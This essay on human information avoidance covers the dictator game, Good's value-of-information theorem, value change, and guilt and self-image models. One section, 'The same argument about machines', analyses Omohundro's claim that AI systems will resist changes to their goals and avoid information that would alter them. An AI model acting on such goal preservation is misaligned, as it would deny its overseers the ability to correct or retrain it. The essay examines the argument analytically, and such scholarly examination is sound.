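# Choosing not to know: what human information avoidance shows about ignorance that protects values

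## What counts as avoiding information, and what it might protect

Information avoidance means declining information that one knows is available and could get with little or no expense or effort. People leave medical results uncollected, skip ratings of their own teaching, and stop checking their savings when the market falls. This looks odd under ordinary decision theory, in which a fact is worth having if it might improve a choice and is harmless otherwise.

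A shopper is holding a coat she likes. The label names the factory, and she could find out on her phone in a minute how it treats its workers. She would say she cares about such things, but she buys the coat without looking. Chicago Booth Review (2021) lists the manufacturing practices behind a purchase among the facts that people call important but still avoid. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a long review for economists, offers an explanation. If the factory is decent, the shopper gains little from knowing, since she would have bought the coat anyway. If it is a sweatshop, she must either give up the coat or wear it with a bad conscience.

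Her case is an example of willful ignorance, which means avoiding information about how one's own actions affect others. The phrase also has a history in law, where American courts have often treated drug couriers who deliberately never asked what was in the package as if they had known.

### Two conditions

Most ignorance is not avoidance. Golman and colleagues set two conditions for ignorance to count as avoidance. First, the person must know that the information exists, because nobody can choose to avoid a report they have never heard of. They don't need to know what it contains; a teacher can know that the course ratings are in without knowing whether they are good. Second, the person must either have free access to the information or be someone who would turn it down even if it were free.

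That last condition is hard to check because it depends on what a person would do if the price were different. Someone who skips an expensive medical test may be saving money, dreading the result, or both, and may even use the price as an excuse to himself. Golman and colleagues review a survey by Sullivan, Lansky and Drake of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18 percent never came back for the result, but only 23 percent of that group said fear had kept them away. So about 4 percent of those tested clearly avoided the news. The rest of those who didn't return may have been busy or unwilling to admit to fear, and the survey doesn't show which.

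Giving up money to stay ignorant is better evidence that people are avoiding information. Ganguly and Tasoff offered people the chance to learn whether they carried two herpes viruses. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid learning about type 1, and 16 percent gave up the same amount to avoid learning about type 2, a sexually transmitted disease that most of them thought was more serious. Laziness does not explain why more people would pay to avoid learning about type 2.

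The same condition separates avoidance from what economists call rational inattention, which means ignoring some facts because attention is limited. Information isn't free if attending to it takes attention away from something else. A hurried shopper who reads no labels is inattentive, but one who studies a coat's fabric, price and washing instructions and stops before the name of the factory is probably avoiding something. Chicago Booth Review describes research by Kaitlin Woolley and Jane Risen, who use the term "cover" for the way people justify skipping one fact by concentrating on another that is also relevant.

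Scholars differ on how broadly to define information avoidance. Golman and colleagues include reading evidence in a biased way, forgetting it, and even sabotaging one's own performance so that a test reveals nothing about one's ability. Kornhauser, in an essay on the meanings of "deliberate ignorance", points out that "ignorance" can mean having no belief, having an unjustified one, or disregarding a fact one knows, and that a person can choose ignorance directly or by choosing to learn something else. *Information Avoidance: Past Perspectives and Future Directions*, a later review in psychology, adds that a definition should specify whether the person acted on purpose and whether postponing counts. *Embodied Irrationality?*, a philosophical essay, proposes separating "knowledge avoidance", a choice about one specific piece of information, from willful ignorance, a more general state. The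 narrow sense, declining an offer of information, is practical for experiments because an observer can record the moment when the person says no.

The word "avoidance" also implies a judgement that the facts may not support. Hicks and colleagues (2024), in *Information avoidance*, trace this judgement to a deeply rooted Western assumption that people ought to want information, which makes avoidance look like a fault to correct. Golman and colleagues judge avoidance less harshly than the writers Hicks and colleagues criticise. They count the pleasure and pain people get from their beliefs as a legitimate part of welfare. Someone at risk of an untreatable genetic disease, for example, may live more happily without the test.

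### The dictator game

Much of the evidence on willful ignorance comes from a laboratory experiment called the dictator game. The experimenter pairs strangers at random, and one of them, the dictator, alone decides how much money each of them receives. They usually play once, for real money, and never learn who the other person was.

The recipient in the dictator game is passive so that fear of rejection can't explain the dictator's generosity. In the ultimatum game, the recipient can reject the proposed split, leaving both players with nothing, so a generous proposal may come from kindness or from fear of rejection. A dictator who cared only about money would keep all of it, so anything that dictators give away needs some other explanation.

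Some versions of the dictator game allow any split, while others offer two options. In the version most relevant to willful ignorance, described in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013), option A pays the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, while option B pays each of them $5. Choosing B costs the dictator $1 and gives the recipient $4 more. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) cast doubt on whether choosing B shows a preference for fairness. They hid the recipient's payoffs behind a button that was free to press, and many dictators didn't press it. The researchers used the term "moral wiggle room" for uncertainty about consequences that lets a person act selfishly without clearly acting unfairly.

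People may also give generously in the dictator game to look fair to others. Spiekermann describes a study in which Ockenfels and Werner recruited 701 members of the public through the website of *Die Welt*, a German newspaper. The pot was either 1,000 or 3,000 euros. Among dictators with the large pot, 2.6 percent gave exactly 500 euros when recipients would learn the size of the pot, compared with 7.6 percent when recipients would not. The likely reason for choosing that sum is that a dictator with 3,000 euros who gives 500 can pass for one who had 1,000 and shared it equally. The effect is small, but it shows that some dictators care more about looking fair than about being fair. It is harder to establish whether they also care about looking fair to themselves.

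### How the reviews sort the motives

Sweeny and colleagues (2010) propose that people avoid information because it may require them to change a belief, require them to do something they don't want to do, or make them feel bad. On this view, people fear the consequences of learning rather than the information itself. The Decision Lab's *Information Avoidance* gives a short account of the theory.

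The motive closest to the shopper's is avoiding a demand for action. Howell and Shepperd argue in *Behavioral Obligation and Information Avoidance* that information threatens a basic need for autonomy when it obliges a person to do something unwanted. The evidence for this is mixed. *Physical health mindsets and information avoidance* reports two later studies in which participants who were told that a high-risk result would mean further tests with a medical provider were generally no more likely to avoid the result than participants who were not told this. The null result calls for some caution, because about one in six participants in each study failed a question checking that they had understood this instruction, and some may have assumed that a bad result would mean a visit to the doctor whatever the experimenter said. But most participants did understand the instruction, and the expected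 effect still did not appear.

Golman and colleagues divide the motives for avoiding information into hedonic and strategic. Hedonic avoidance guards against the immediate feelings that information would cause. Its motives include anxiety, fear of regret, the wish to stay optimistic, and attachment to beliefs in which one has invested years of effort. Strategic avoidance guards against a later action, whether one's own or someone else's. A union leader may refuse to poll the members about an offer so that he cannot reveal to management a weakness he does not know about. A diner who would rather not see the calories in a dessert is trying to influence her own choice. Golman and colleagues also class moral wiggle room as a strategy aimed at oneself, although they concede that an excuse one can give oneself will often serve for other people too.

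The third review, *Homo Ignorans* (2016) by Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel, defines deliberate ignorance as the conscious choice not to seek or use information. It lists six functions this choice can serve: regulating emotion and avoiding regret, preserving suspense and surprise, improving performance, gaining a strategic advantage, keeping a judgement impartial, and managing more information than anyone could absorb. An examiner who marks papers without seeing the candidates' names is deliberately ignorant in this sense, and most people would call that good practice.

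The three schemes overlap a lot, and none has a separate category for information that would change what a person wants. Sweeny's group refers to changed beliefs. Golman and colleagues come closest when they discuss Bénabou and Tirole's proposal that people avoid threats to their identity partly to stay motivated to live by their ideals.

### Triggered values and changed values

The shopper's ignorance could protect her purchase from a value she already holds, or it could protect her current values from change. Suppose she already cares how factories treat their workers. Her concern has no effect on the purchase while she knows nothing about this factory, but it would decide the purchase if she learned that the place was a sweatshop. Concern for workers is then a triggered value, one she already holds but that governs her choice only once she knows a certain fact. Now suppose she doesn't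 care about working conditions, but suspects that a documentary about garment workers would make her care. Her concern after the film would be a changed value, one that is different from what it was before she got the information.

Let *U* be the score she gives each possible outcome, which represents her values, and let *p* be her beliefs about the world. She chooses the action with the highest expected *U*, given *p*. When a fact triggers a value, *p* changes and her best action may change too, but *U* stays the same. When information changes her values, a new score *V* replaces *U*, and from then on she chooses the action with the highest expected *V*.

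Value-protective ignorance includes both avoiding information because it would change one's values and avoiding it because it would make one act on a value one would rather not act on. The two cases should be judged differently. A shopper with a triggered value would agree today that she ought not to buy the coat if the factory is a sweatshop, and her ignorance keeps her from applying that standard. The shopper who avoids the documentary can defend herself by her current values, *U*. Judged by *U*, she will choose badly if she later acts on *V*, however well informed she is, and skipping the film prevents that. The defence fails if she now values being open to persuasion, since *U* would then give her a reason to watch.

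In some real cases, information can change a belief first and create a new want later. Golman and colleagues discuss nonsmokers who overestimate the dangers of cigarettes and avoid accurate figures for fear that reassurance would tempt them to start. The figures themselves would only correct a belief, but if the nonsmokers then started smoking, they might well develop a craving they did not have before.

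Spiekermann separates facts about what an action does from facts about which norms apply to it. A frequent flyer may avoid learning how much carbon dioxide his flights emit, and may also persuade himself that the norm against needless emissions is looser than it is, or that nobody else follows it. Ignorance of the emissions fits the triggered case well. Ignorance of norms is harder to classify, because learning that a stricter rule applies might activate a wish he already has to do the right thing, or might give him a new standard.

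An experiment by Konow, which Spiekermann reports at length, suggests that self-interest can also alter the standard. Dictators and recipients each stuffed ten envelopes, but Konow credited the dictators at a higher rate that everyone knew to be arbitrary. When dictators divided the joint earnings, they kept 59 percent on average. Konow then asked them to divide money between two other people in the same positions, with nothing at stake for themselves. Among those whose choices fitted the theory, 39 percent still favoured the person with the higher rate. People in a control group, who had never divided money on their own behalf, split it equally. The dictators may have come to believe in the rule that had benefited them, or they may have favoured the person whose position resembled their own. Spiekermann does not think the experiment can fully rule out the second explanation. If the first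 is right, a value that someone "already holds" is less fixed than the notation makes it look.

Changed values matter for artificial agents because an agent that judges the future by its present goals has a reason to avoid anything that would change those goals. This includes accurate information, if learning it would change what the agent wants.

### Rational, motivated, learnable

Whether such ignorance is rational depends on whether it leaves the person better off by her own standard. Under certain assumptions, free information provably cannot hurt a lone decision-maker, so anyone who defends ignorance has to say which assumption fails. Experiments can then show whether the ignorance had the intended benefit. In a study that Golman and colleagues summarise, Huck, Szech and Wenner paid people either 1 euro or 10 cents per tedious task and let some of them choose whether to learn their rate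 before starting. Of those given the choice, 31.6 percent declined. They performed as well as people who had learned that their rate was high, and better than people who had learned that it was low. Not knowing seems to have helped many of them stay motivated.

Ignorance is motivated when a person declines to learn a fact because of what she would then be obliged to do or how she would feel. People can also refuse out of haste, confusion, indifference or a sincere moral view. Spiekermann and Weiss suggest that some people think fairness requires sacrifice only when the consequences are certain, which would make their choices under uncertainty principled by their own standards. The useful evidence comes from experiments that change what people would be obliged to do if they knew the fact, while keeping the effort of learning it the same. If refusals rise and fall with that obligation, haste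 is a poor explanation. Comparing people who learned the fact with people who did not is much weaker evidence, because those who choose to learn may have been more generous to begin with.

Language models learn from text that people have written, so they might learn from it to avoid information. A model that declines free information in a test may have learned to avoid it, but it may also be repeating the results of a famous experiment or responding to an accident of wording. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by testing the model on unfamiliar scenarios with the same structure, especially if they varied what the hidden fact would oblige the model to do. To learn where the habit came from, they would have to compare models trained on text that differed in how often people avoided information.

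## When refusing free information is rational

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide than one based on less. In his example, a bettor can estimate a horse's chances from just the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from everything he knows about the race. Ayer was attacking the theory that probability is a logical relation between statements. On that theory both estimates are correct, yet anyone would rather bet on the one that uses more evidence.

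In a three-page note in 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing, and expects to gain if the evidence might change her choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces several forerunners. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson made a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the result independently in 1954. Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had already proved it in a two-page note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), which Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986.

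Good's theorem is the main reason why willful ignorance looks irrational.

### The proof

A decision-maker must choose one action and may first look at some evidence for free. She gives each possible outcome a score, called its utility. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. She chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

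Let *e* stand for a possible result of looking and *x* for an action. Write EU(*x* | *e*) for the expected utility of *x* once she has seen *e* and updated her probabilities. Before she looks, the expected utility of *x* is the average of these figures over all the results she might see:

EU(*x*) = Σ P(*e*) · EU(*x* | *e*)

If she doesn't look, she must settle on one action for all the results together. The best she can do is

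Not looking: the largest value, over all *x*, of Σ P(*e*) · EU(*x* | *e*)

If she looks, she can pick a different action for each result:

Looking: Σ P(*e*) · [the largest value, over all *x*, of EU(*x* | *e*)]

Given any single result, the best action is at least as good as the one she would have chosen without looking. Since this holds for every result, it holds for the average, so looking is at least as good as not looking. The two are equal only when one action is best whatever she sees.

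She can always look at the information and then do what she would have done without it. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) restates the theorem as saying that a Bayesian agent trusts a better-informed version of itself. That version wants the same things and knows more, so the agent loses nothing by letting it choose.

The guarantee covers only the expected result, so free information can still make a particular result worse. A forecast of sunshine can persuade someone to leave her umbrella at home on a day when it rains. She would have stayed dry if she hadn't checked, but checking was still the better policy.

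### What the proof takes for granted

The proof uses one set of utilities both to choose her action after she sees the evidence and to judge that choice beforehand, so it no longer works if the evidence changes her values.

Her utility must also depend on what happens, not on what she believes. If she feels guilty or thinks less of herself when she learns what her choice does to a stranger, the formulas don't include that harm.

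She has to update by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Otherwise her revised probabilities may not average out to her original ones, in which case the first equation fails. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of a colour in bad light.

Finally, Good's theorem assumes that nobody else reacts to what she knows. It therefore does not apply to the union leader who refuses to poll his members, because what he knows would affect how management bargains. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that such reactions can make information harmful. The paper also lists some more technical conditions. Her choice must not change the probabilities of the states she is uncertain about,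 and she must be able to count on her later self to carry out the plan that looks best now.

The philosopher Wheeler describes a piece of Bayesian lore that the theorem has no real exceptions, only cases where learning has a hidden cost. That is often a fair description, but whether a particular refusal is reasonable still depends on what the cost is and whether the person is right to count it.

### A dictator with a button

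In the hidden-payoff game, option A still pays the dictator $6 and option B $5, but the recipient's payoffs now depend on which of two equally likely states the experimenter has set up. The dictator can find out which by pressing the button. Option A is bad for the recipient in the conflicting-interest state and good for both players in the aligned-interest state.

Suppose the dictator's utility is her own payoff plus *a* times the recipient's, where *a* measures how much she cares about the recipient. At *a* = 0 she cares only about her own money, and at *a* = 1 she values the recipient's dollar as much as her own.

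| | Conflicting-interest state | Aligned-interest state |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | (6, 1), worth 6 + *a* | (6, 5), worth 6 + 5*a* |
| Option B | (5, 5), worth 5 + 5*a* | (5, 1), worth 5 + *a* |

If she doesn't look, she expects the recipient to get $3 on average under either option. Option A gives her a dollar more, so she chooses it, and her expected utility is 6 + 3*a*.

If she looks and finds the aligned-interest state, she takes A again. In the conflicting-interest state, B costs her $1 and gives the recipient $4 more, so she prefers B if 4*a* is more than 1. If she plans to take B there and A otherwise, her expected utility is half of (5 + 5*a*) plus half of (6 + 5*a*), or 5.5 + 5*a*. Compared with not looking, this plan changes her expected utility by 2*a* − 0.5.

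The change is positive for anyone whose *a* is above 1/4. A dictator with a weight of 0.5, for instance, expects to gain 0.5 by pressing the button. A dictator whose weight is below 1/4 would take A whatever the button revealed, so she neither gains nor loses by pressing it.

This result applies to triggered values. The shopper who would give up the coat if she learned the truth is like a dictator with a weight of 0.5, and she ought to look by her own present standard. As long as Good's assumptions hold, a value that someone already has is never a reason to avoid the fact that would trigger it. If she still refuses, either she is making a mistake or not knowing gives her some benefit that the table leaves out.

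### When looking changes the weight

The case is different when information changes a person's values. Suppose a dictator gives the recipient's payoff a weight of 0.1. She correctly foresees that once she sees what the recipient stands to get, this stranger will seem more real to her and the weight will rise to 0.5.

If she doesn't press the button, she takes A. If she presses it and finds the conflicting-interest state, she will take B, because by then she will have the higher weight. At her present weight of 0.1, B is worth 5.5 in that state and A is worth 6.1, so taking B would lose her 0.6. That state occurs half the time, so her expected loss from pressing is 0.3. She therefore has a good reason not to press the button, and would pay up to 30 cents to have it taken away.

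The size of the rise matters only if it changes which option she takes. At a weight of 0.2 she would still choose A and lose nothing, while any weight above 1/4 would produce the same loss of 0.3. The loss is larger for people who are more selfish now, and reaches 0.5 for someone with a weight of zero, although such people may also be the least likely to expect their weight to rise. Fear of becoming more selfish gives no reason to refuse the information in this game, because a dictator whose weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 would take A whether or not she looked.

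If she could lock in option A before pressing the button, she would also escape the problem, because she would lose nothing by looking. This suggests a way to tell her apart from someone who refuses because knowing would be painful, since a painful fact is still painful after the choice is final. The test isn't perfect, because she might also worry about what a weight of 0.5 would make her do outside the laboratory.

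### The same argument about machines

Her refusal depends on judging her later choice by her present weight. Judged by the weight of 0.5 that she would have after looking, pressing the button is worth 8.0 and leaving it alone is worth 7.5, so she would gain 0.5. Whether she should look therefore depends on which weight is used, even though the facts of the case are the same under both.

Arguments about artificial intelligence often rely on the same assumption. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to develop certain drives unless their designers counteract them. One is a drive to protect their utility functions from modification, which Omohundro claims almost all such systems will have. A system built to make paperclips can predict that it would make fewer of them if its goal changed, so its present goal gives it a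 reason to prevent the change. Omohundro allows that some systems would want to modify their utility functions.

Later formal work on agents that can rewrite their own goals makes the conditions explicit. Such an agent leaves its goals alone if it foresees what a change would lead to and scores that future by its present utility function. An agent that instead scored each future by whatever utility function it would have at the time would have a reason to adopt whichever values produce the highest scores. In the dictator game, it could set its weight on the other player's payoff to 100, look, and collect an expected score of 505.5, although no one in the game would be richer than if it had looked with a weight of 0.5.

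That is a good argument for using a single standard throughout, but the weight of 0.5 would also be a single standard. Using the present standard needs further justification.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges the argument for goal preservation. An agent is instrumentally irrational only if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. An agent that abandons a goal will do worse at achieving it, but it no longer has that goal, so at no point is it failing to pursue a goal of its own. On this view the dictator may refuse to look, but she wouldn't be irrational if she looked and let her weight change.

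The obvious reply is that she decides whether to press the button while her weight is still 0.1. An expected-utility maximiser compares actions by all their foreseeable consequences, including her own later choices, so for such an agent pressing is a mistake at the moment she does it. The timing problem does show that comparing actions this way is a stronger requirement than the ordinary idea of taking the means to one's ends. Whether real systems will protect their goals then depends on whether they work like expected-utility maximisers whose utilities cover the distant future, and that depends on how people build them.

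In a comment on the paper, one of its authors adds that an agent who believes some outcome is wrong may have a reason not to become someone who would bring it about. That would be a moral reason, so the general argument about AI systems can't rely on it, because AI systems may not have moral reasons.

### Why should present values decide?

If the dictator had consistently avoided information to protect her values at fifteen, she would have missed most of the books and people that gave her the values she is now protecting. She could have given the same natural defence then as now, that she had no other values to choose with. Many people would be glad that they didn't avoid such influences at that age.

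The theory can accommodate part of this objection, since a dictator who values being open to persuasion should look if that openness is worth more than 0.3 to her. A person who doesn't value openness at all is a harder case. Her own values give her no reason to look, so the critic has to say that those values are wrong.

Another reply is that some changes of value are more like discoveries. London and Mohseni give the example of an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. Their claims seem to conflict until they think harder and realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they care about. London and Mohseni call this value refinement and prove a counterpart to Good's theorem for it. Reflecting has a positive expected value if a person's present valuation of an option equals the average of the valuations she might reach on reflection,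 and she thinks she might discover a difference that matters.

Their model concerns finer descriptions of options rather than weights on other people, but the idea also applies to the dictator. Suppose her weight is now 0.2, and she thinks that looking will change it to either 0 or 0.4 with equal chance, regardless of which state she finds. If she regards the new weight as a more accurate measure of what she cares about, she judges each result by that new weight. She gains nothing from looking if it is 0 and gains 0.3 if it is 0.4, for an average gain of 0.15. If she regards the new weight as a distortion, she judges both results by her current weight of 0.2. She then loses 0.1 if the weight rises to 0.4, for an average loss of 0.05. The odds and her eventual choices are the same in both calculations.

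The dictator who expects to go from 0.1 to 0.5 violates the condition about averages, because she knows which way she will move. If she thought 0.5 was the better estimate of what she cares about, she could adopt it today. Since she hasn't, she presumably sees the change as something that would happen to her, like taking a pill that made her generous, rather than something she would learn. This argument has a gap, because people sometimes believe they ought to care more about something but can't bring themselves to do so until they see it. Someone like that might press the button to become the person she already thinks she should be.

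The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a deeper problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Her cases include having a first child and becoming a vampire. Nobody can know beforehand what such an experience will be like, and it may also change what the person cares about most. The person therefore can't assign the outcome a utility in the usual way, and even if she could, it would be unclear whether to use her current preferences or her later ones. Paul suggests that such a choice can be rational if it is based on wanting to discover who she will become, rather than on how much she expects to like the experience.

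The button is a milder case. The dictator's present utilities concern only the money, so she doesn't need to know how it will feel to care more about strangers. She needs to know the probability that looking will push her weight above 1/4, which she could estimate from what happened to other people. If that probability is one in three, her expected loss is 0.1. Paul doubts that statistics about others can replace one's own view of a life-changing choice, but they seem good enough for a choice over a few dollars. The documentary about garment workers lies somewhere in between, because its effect on the viewer may matter to her apart from anything she buys afterwards.

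Paul's question about which preferences to use remains. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that people give some weight to the values of their past, present and future selves. If the dictator gives her later values a share *w* and her present ones the rest, looking is worth 0.8*w* − 0.3, so she should look if *w* is above 3/8. This calculation assumes that both sets of values are measured on the same scale. That is easy to assume when both count her own dollars at face value, but much harder when the change affects everything she cares about. It also isn't obvious what she owes to the self with a weight of 0.5, since that self will exist only if she looks.

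None of these replies proves that present values have authority. The case for refusing is strongest when the person would still see the change as damage after thinking about it, and much weaker when she merely hasn't thought about it.

### Ignorance as self-discipline

People also expect their preferences to change without their learning anything new. Someone who plans on Monday to skip dessert on Friday may well want it by then. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, show how such a person can have a reason to stop learning even when learning is free. In their model, she repeatedly decides whether to consume something that will affect her later welfare by an unknown amount, and she can't commit in advance to what she will consume or learn.

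In an example with invented numbers, a woman decides each day whether to smoke. A day's smoking gives her a pleasure of 4 that day and a harm of either 6 or 14 later, with equal chance. She could learn which from a free report. She counts everything that happens after today at half its value.

If she hasn't read the report, the harm she expects from smoking today is 10, which she counts as 5. That is more than the benefit of 4, so she doesn't smoke. If the report puts the harm at 14, she counts it as 7 and still doesn't smoke. But if the report puts it at 6, she counts it as 3 and smokes, for a net gain of 1.

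The problem is that she will reason the same way tomorrow. Today, she counts tomorrow's pleasure as only 2, because it is also in the future, and the harm as 3, so she would like to smoke today and never again. If she reads the report and the harm turns out to be 6, she will smoke today and every day after that. She gains 1 today and loses 1 for each later day, so with more than one later day, reading the report leaves her worse off. She does better to leave it unread and go on believing that smoking is probably too dangerous.

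This works only if she expects to leave the report closed tomorrow as well. If she is going to read it tomorrow anyway, she may as well read it now and have today's cigarette. If there were a known last day, she would have no future self to restrain on that day, so she would read the report. Knowing that, she would read it the day before, and so on back to the first day. With no fixed end, continued ignorance can be an equilibrium, meaning that each day's choice makes sense given what she expects to do on the others.

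Carrillo and Mariotti prove that every equilibrium with this kind of ignorance leaves all of the person's successive selves better off than the equilibrium in which she learns everything. The smoker's ignorance is therefore easier to defend than the dictator's, because the dictator's present self gains from ignorance while the self she would have become loses. The smoker doesn't have to claim special authority for today's values, since tomorrow's self benefits too. Her ignorance does have a drawback that doesn't appear in the example. If the smaller harm were 2 rather than 6, she would be giving up a pleasure that was worth the harm even by her long-term standard.

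Ignorance can also loosen self-control. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58 percent of participants ignored free calorie information. Those at risk from overeating then consumed significantly more. The paper's explanation is that the information would have made them feel guilty. In Carrillo and Mariotti's model a person stays ignorant in order to abstain, while these diners seem to have stayed ignorant in order to indulge. A refusal alone doesn't show which motive a person has. It helps to know what they believe by default, because ignorance restrains someone who assumes the worst but leaves someone who assumes the best free to carry on.

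### Refusing because of risk or vague beliefs

Some philosophers reject part of the decision theory that Good used. Lara Buchak holds that a rational person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Her rule starts with the value of an action's worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by some function of the probability of doing at least that well. Ordinary expected utility uses the probability itself. A cautious person might use its square, so that a 50 percent chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of the improvement's value.

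In *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance*, Kinney and Bright apply her theory to people who prefer not to learn about their own social advantages. In their example, John, who is white, can buy a train ticket for $50 or borrow his roommate's pass, but he will have to pay a $250 fine if a conductor examines the pass closely. He thinks there is a 20 percent chance that conductors are biased in favour of white passengers. If they are, the chance that one will examine his pass closely is 10 percent, and if they aren't, it is 50 percent. He can find out for free whether they are biased.

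Without the information, John buys the ticket and loses $50. With it, he would use the pass if there were a bias and buy the ticket otherwise. His average loss would then be $45, so someone minimising his average loss would pay up to $5 to know. But the informed plan also carries a 2 percent chance of the fine, because even a biased conductor sometimes looks closely. If John squares the probabilities, that plan is worth about −$56, worse than the certain $50 loss, so he would rather not know.

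Buchak's explanation, in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), is that evidence can mislead someone into an action that turns out worse than the one she would otherwise have taken. For a cautious person, the possible gains may not make up for that risk. In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2019), Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if this sort of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can sometimes be commendable even for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs. They leave open whether that is a reason to accept such avoidance or to reject the caution.

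Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs have argued that only expected-utility maximisers are rational, but Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, maintains that their arguments fail. The result also assumes that John will do whatever seems best to him once he knows. Campbell-Moore and Salow point out that Good's conclusion holds again if people can make a plan and stick to it. John could then resolve to buy a ticket whatever he learned, and the information would not harm him.

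Vague beliefs can have a similar effect. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to people who have a range of probabilities instead of a single one, at least under the plausible existing rules for how they should choose. Suppose a woman can take $4 or bet on a fair coin that pays $10 for heads. She judges each option by the lowest expected payoff that her beliefs allow, so the bet is worth $5 and she prefers it. Someone then offers to tell her whether the coin landed the same way as a second coin, whose bias is completely unknown to her. Either answer would make her probability of heads depend on the second coin's bias, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. The bet's lowest expected payoff would drop to zero and she would take the $4. She can foresee this, so she would rather not be told.

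Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld found further exceptions in 2008, which London and Mohseni summarise. Some involve a person who assigns probabilities to infinitely many possibilities, but whose probabilities for the parts don't add up to her probability for the whole set. Every result she might see could then move her towards an action she now thinks worse.

These exceptions are real, but they don't apply to the dictator. John's information leaves him unsure whether a conductor will check his pass, and the woman still doesn't know how the coin landed. Pressing the button tells the dictator exactly which of two states she is in. If the weight she puts on the recipient's money is steady at 0.5, looking gives her 7.5 instead of 6.5 in the conflicting-interest state and 8.5 either way in the aligned-interest state. She does at least as well in both, so caution gives her no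 reason to refuse, however vague her beliefs are about which state she is in. If she still doesn't press the button, and isn't confused or in a hurry, she must care about something besides the money she and the recipient receive.

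## Models in which ignorance spares guilt or self-image

A dictator who would be fair if informed may still choose not to press the button that would inform her. Most explanations assume that her utility depends on what she believes, either about the recipient or about herself, as well as on what happens.

### Guilt that depends on knowing

Suppose a dictator gives no weight to the recipient's money but feels guilty if she takes option A knowing that it leaves the recipient with $1 instead of $5. Let *g* be the size of that guilt in dollars. In the simplest version of the model, she feels no guilt if she takes A without knowing what it leaves the recipient.

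If she doesn't look, she takes A and gets 6. If she looks and finds the aligned-interest state, she takes A with a clear conscience and again gets 6. In the conflicting-interest state, she must choose between 6 − *g* for taking A and 5 for taking B, so she loses either *g* or 1, whichever is smaller. That state comes up half the time:

Expected cost of looking = ½ · min(*g*, 1)

Learning the information makes a person worse off whenever *g* is above zero, so anyone who can feel this guilt, and has no other concern for the recipient, will avoid it.

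With *g* = 0.6, the dictator would take A even after seeing the harm, because 5.4 is better than 5. Looking gives her 5.7 on average, 30 cents less than not looking. With *g* = 2, she would switch to B, because 5 is better than 4. Looking then gives her 5.5 on average, 50 cents less than not looking. Only the dictator with *g* = 2 shows the puzzling pattern of acting fairly when informed but choosing not to be informed.

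Guilt of this kind has no effect on people who care enough about the recipient. A dictator who gives the recipient's money a weight above 1/4 still gains by looking, however strongly she would feel guilt, because she would choose B willingly and have nothing to feel guilty about.

Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues, in *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, explain moral wiggle room in much the same way. People could look and still choose selfishly, but then they would feel guilty. They also warn against models that only rename the behaviour they are meant to explain, as Molière's doctor does when he says that opium makes people sleepy because it has sleep-inducing properties. The simple guilt model is open to this criticism, since it just assumes that a 50 percent chance of harming someone doesn't trouble the dictator.

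If her guilt is instead proportional to the chance of harm, she feels half of *g* in guilt when she takes A without looking. With *g* = 0.6, she gets 5.7 whether or not she looks. With *g* = 2, she gets 5 if she doesn't look and 5.5 if she does, so she presses the button. Guilt causes avoidance only if an even chance of doing harm feels less than half as bad as the certainty of doing it. Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, make this point about guilt and pity in general.

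If guilt rises with the square of the probability, for example, an even chance feels a quarter as bad as certainty. A dictator with *g* = 0.6 then gets 5.85 by not looking and 5.7 by looking, so she doesn't look. A dictator with *g* = 3 gets 5.25 by not looking and 5.5 by looking, so she looks. The people most prone to guilt therefore press the button in this version, although in the simplest version they are among those who most want to avoid it.

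### Moral rules and duties

In a 1995 working paper, *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*, the economist Matthew Rabin suggested that people often treat morality as a limit on the pursuit of self-interest rather than as one of the things they want. Someone who wants strangers to do well has a reason to find out how to help them, while someone who is only obeying a limit would be happy to find that it doesn't apply.

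Suppose a dictator never takes an option that is more than 60 percent likely to leave the recipient with $1. Before she looks, the chance is 50 percent, so she can take A and get $6. If she looks, half the time she learns that A is certain to do harm and has to settle for $5. The other half of the time she learns that A is harmless and gets the same $6 she could have had without looking. She would therefore pay up to 50 cents not to know. If her limit were 30 percent, she couldn't take either option until she looked, so she would press the button to find out.

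In *I Don't Want to Hear About It* (2011), Karine Nyborg applies a similar idea to consumers who want to do their duty. She builds on an earlier model of moral motivation, which Bénabou and Henkel (2025) summarise in *Identity as Self-Image*. In that model, a person loses more self-esteem the further her action falls short of an ideal. The ideal is the action that would be best for society if everyone took it.

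The ideal depends on the facts. Suppose a householder believes that paying extra for green electricity does nothing for the climate. Her ideal extra payment is then zero, which is what she pays, so her conscience is clear. If a leaflet persuades her that the scheme works and that her ideal payment is $10 a month, she must either pay or think less of herself. If it confirms that the scheme is useless, she is no better off than before. Nyborg shows that duty-minded consumers who start with a low enough opinion of what their contributions achieve will pay to avoid information.

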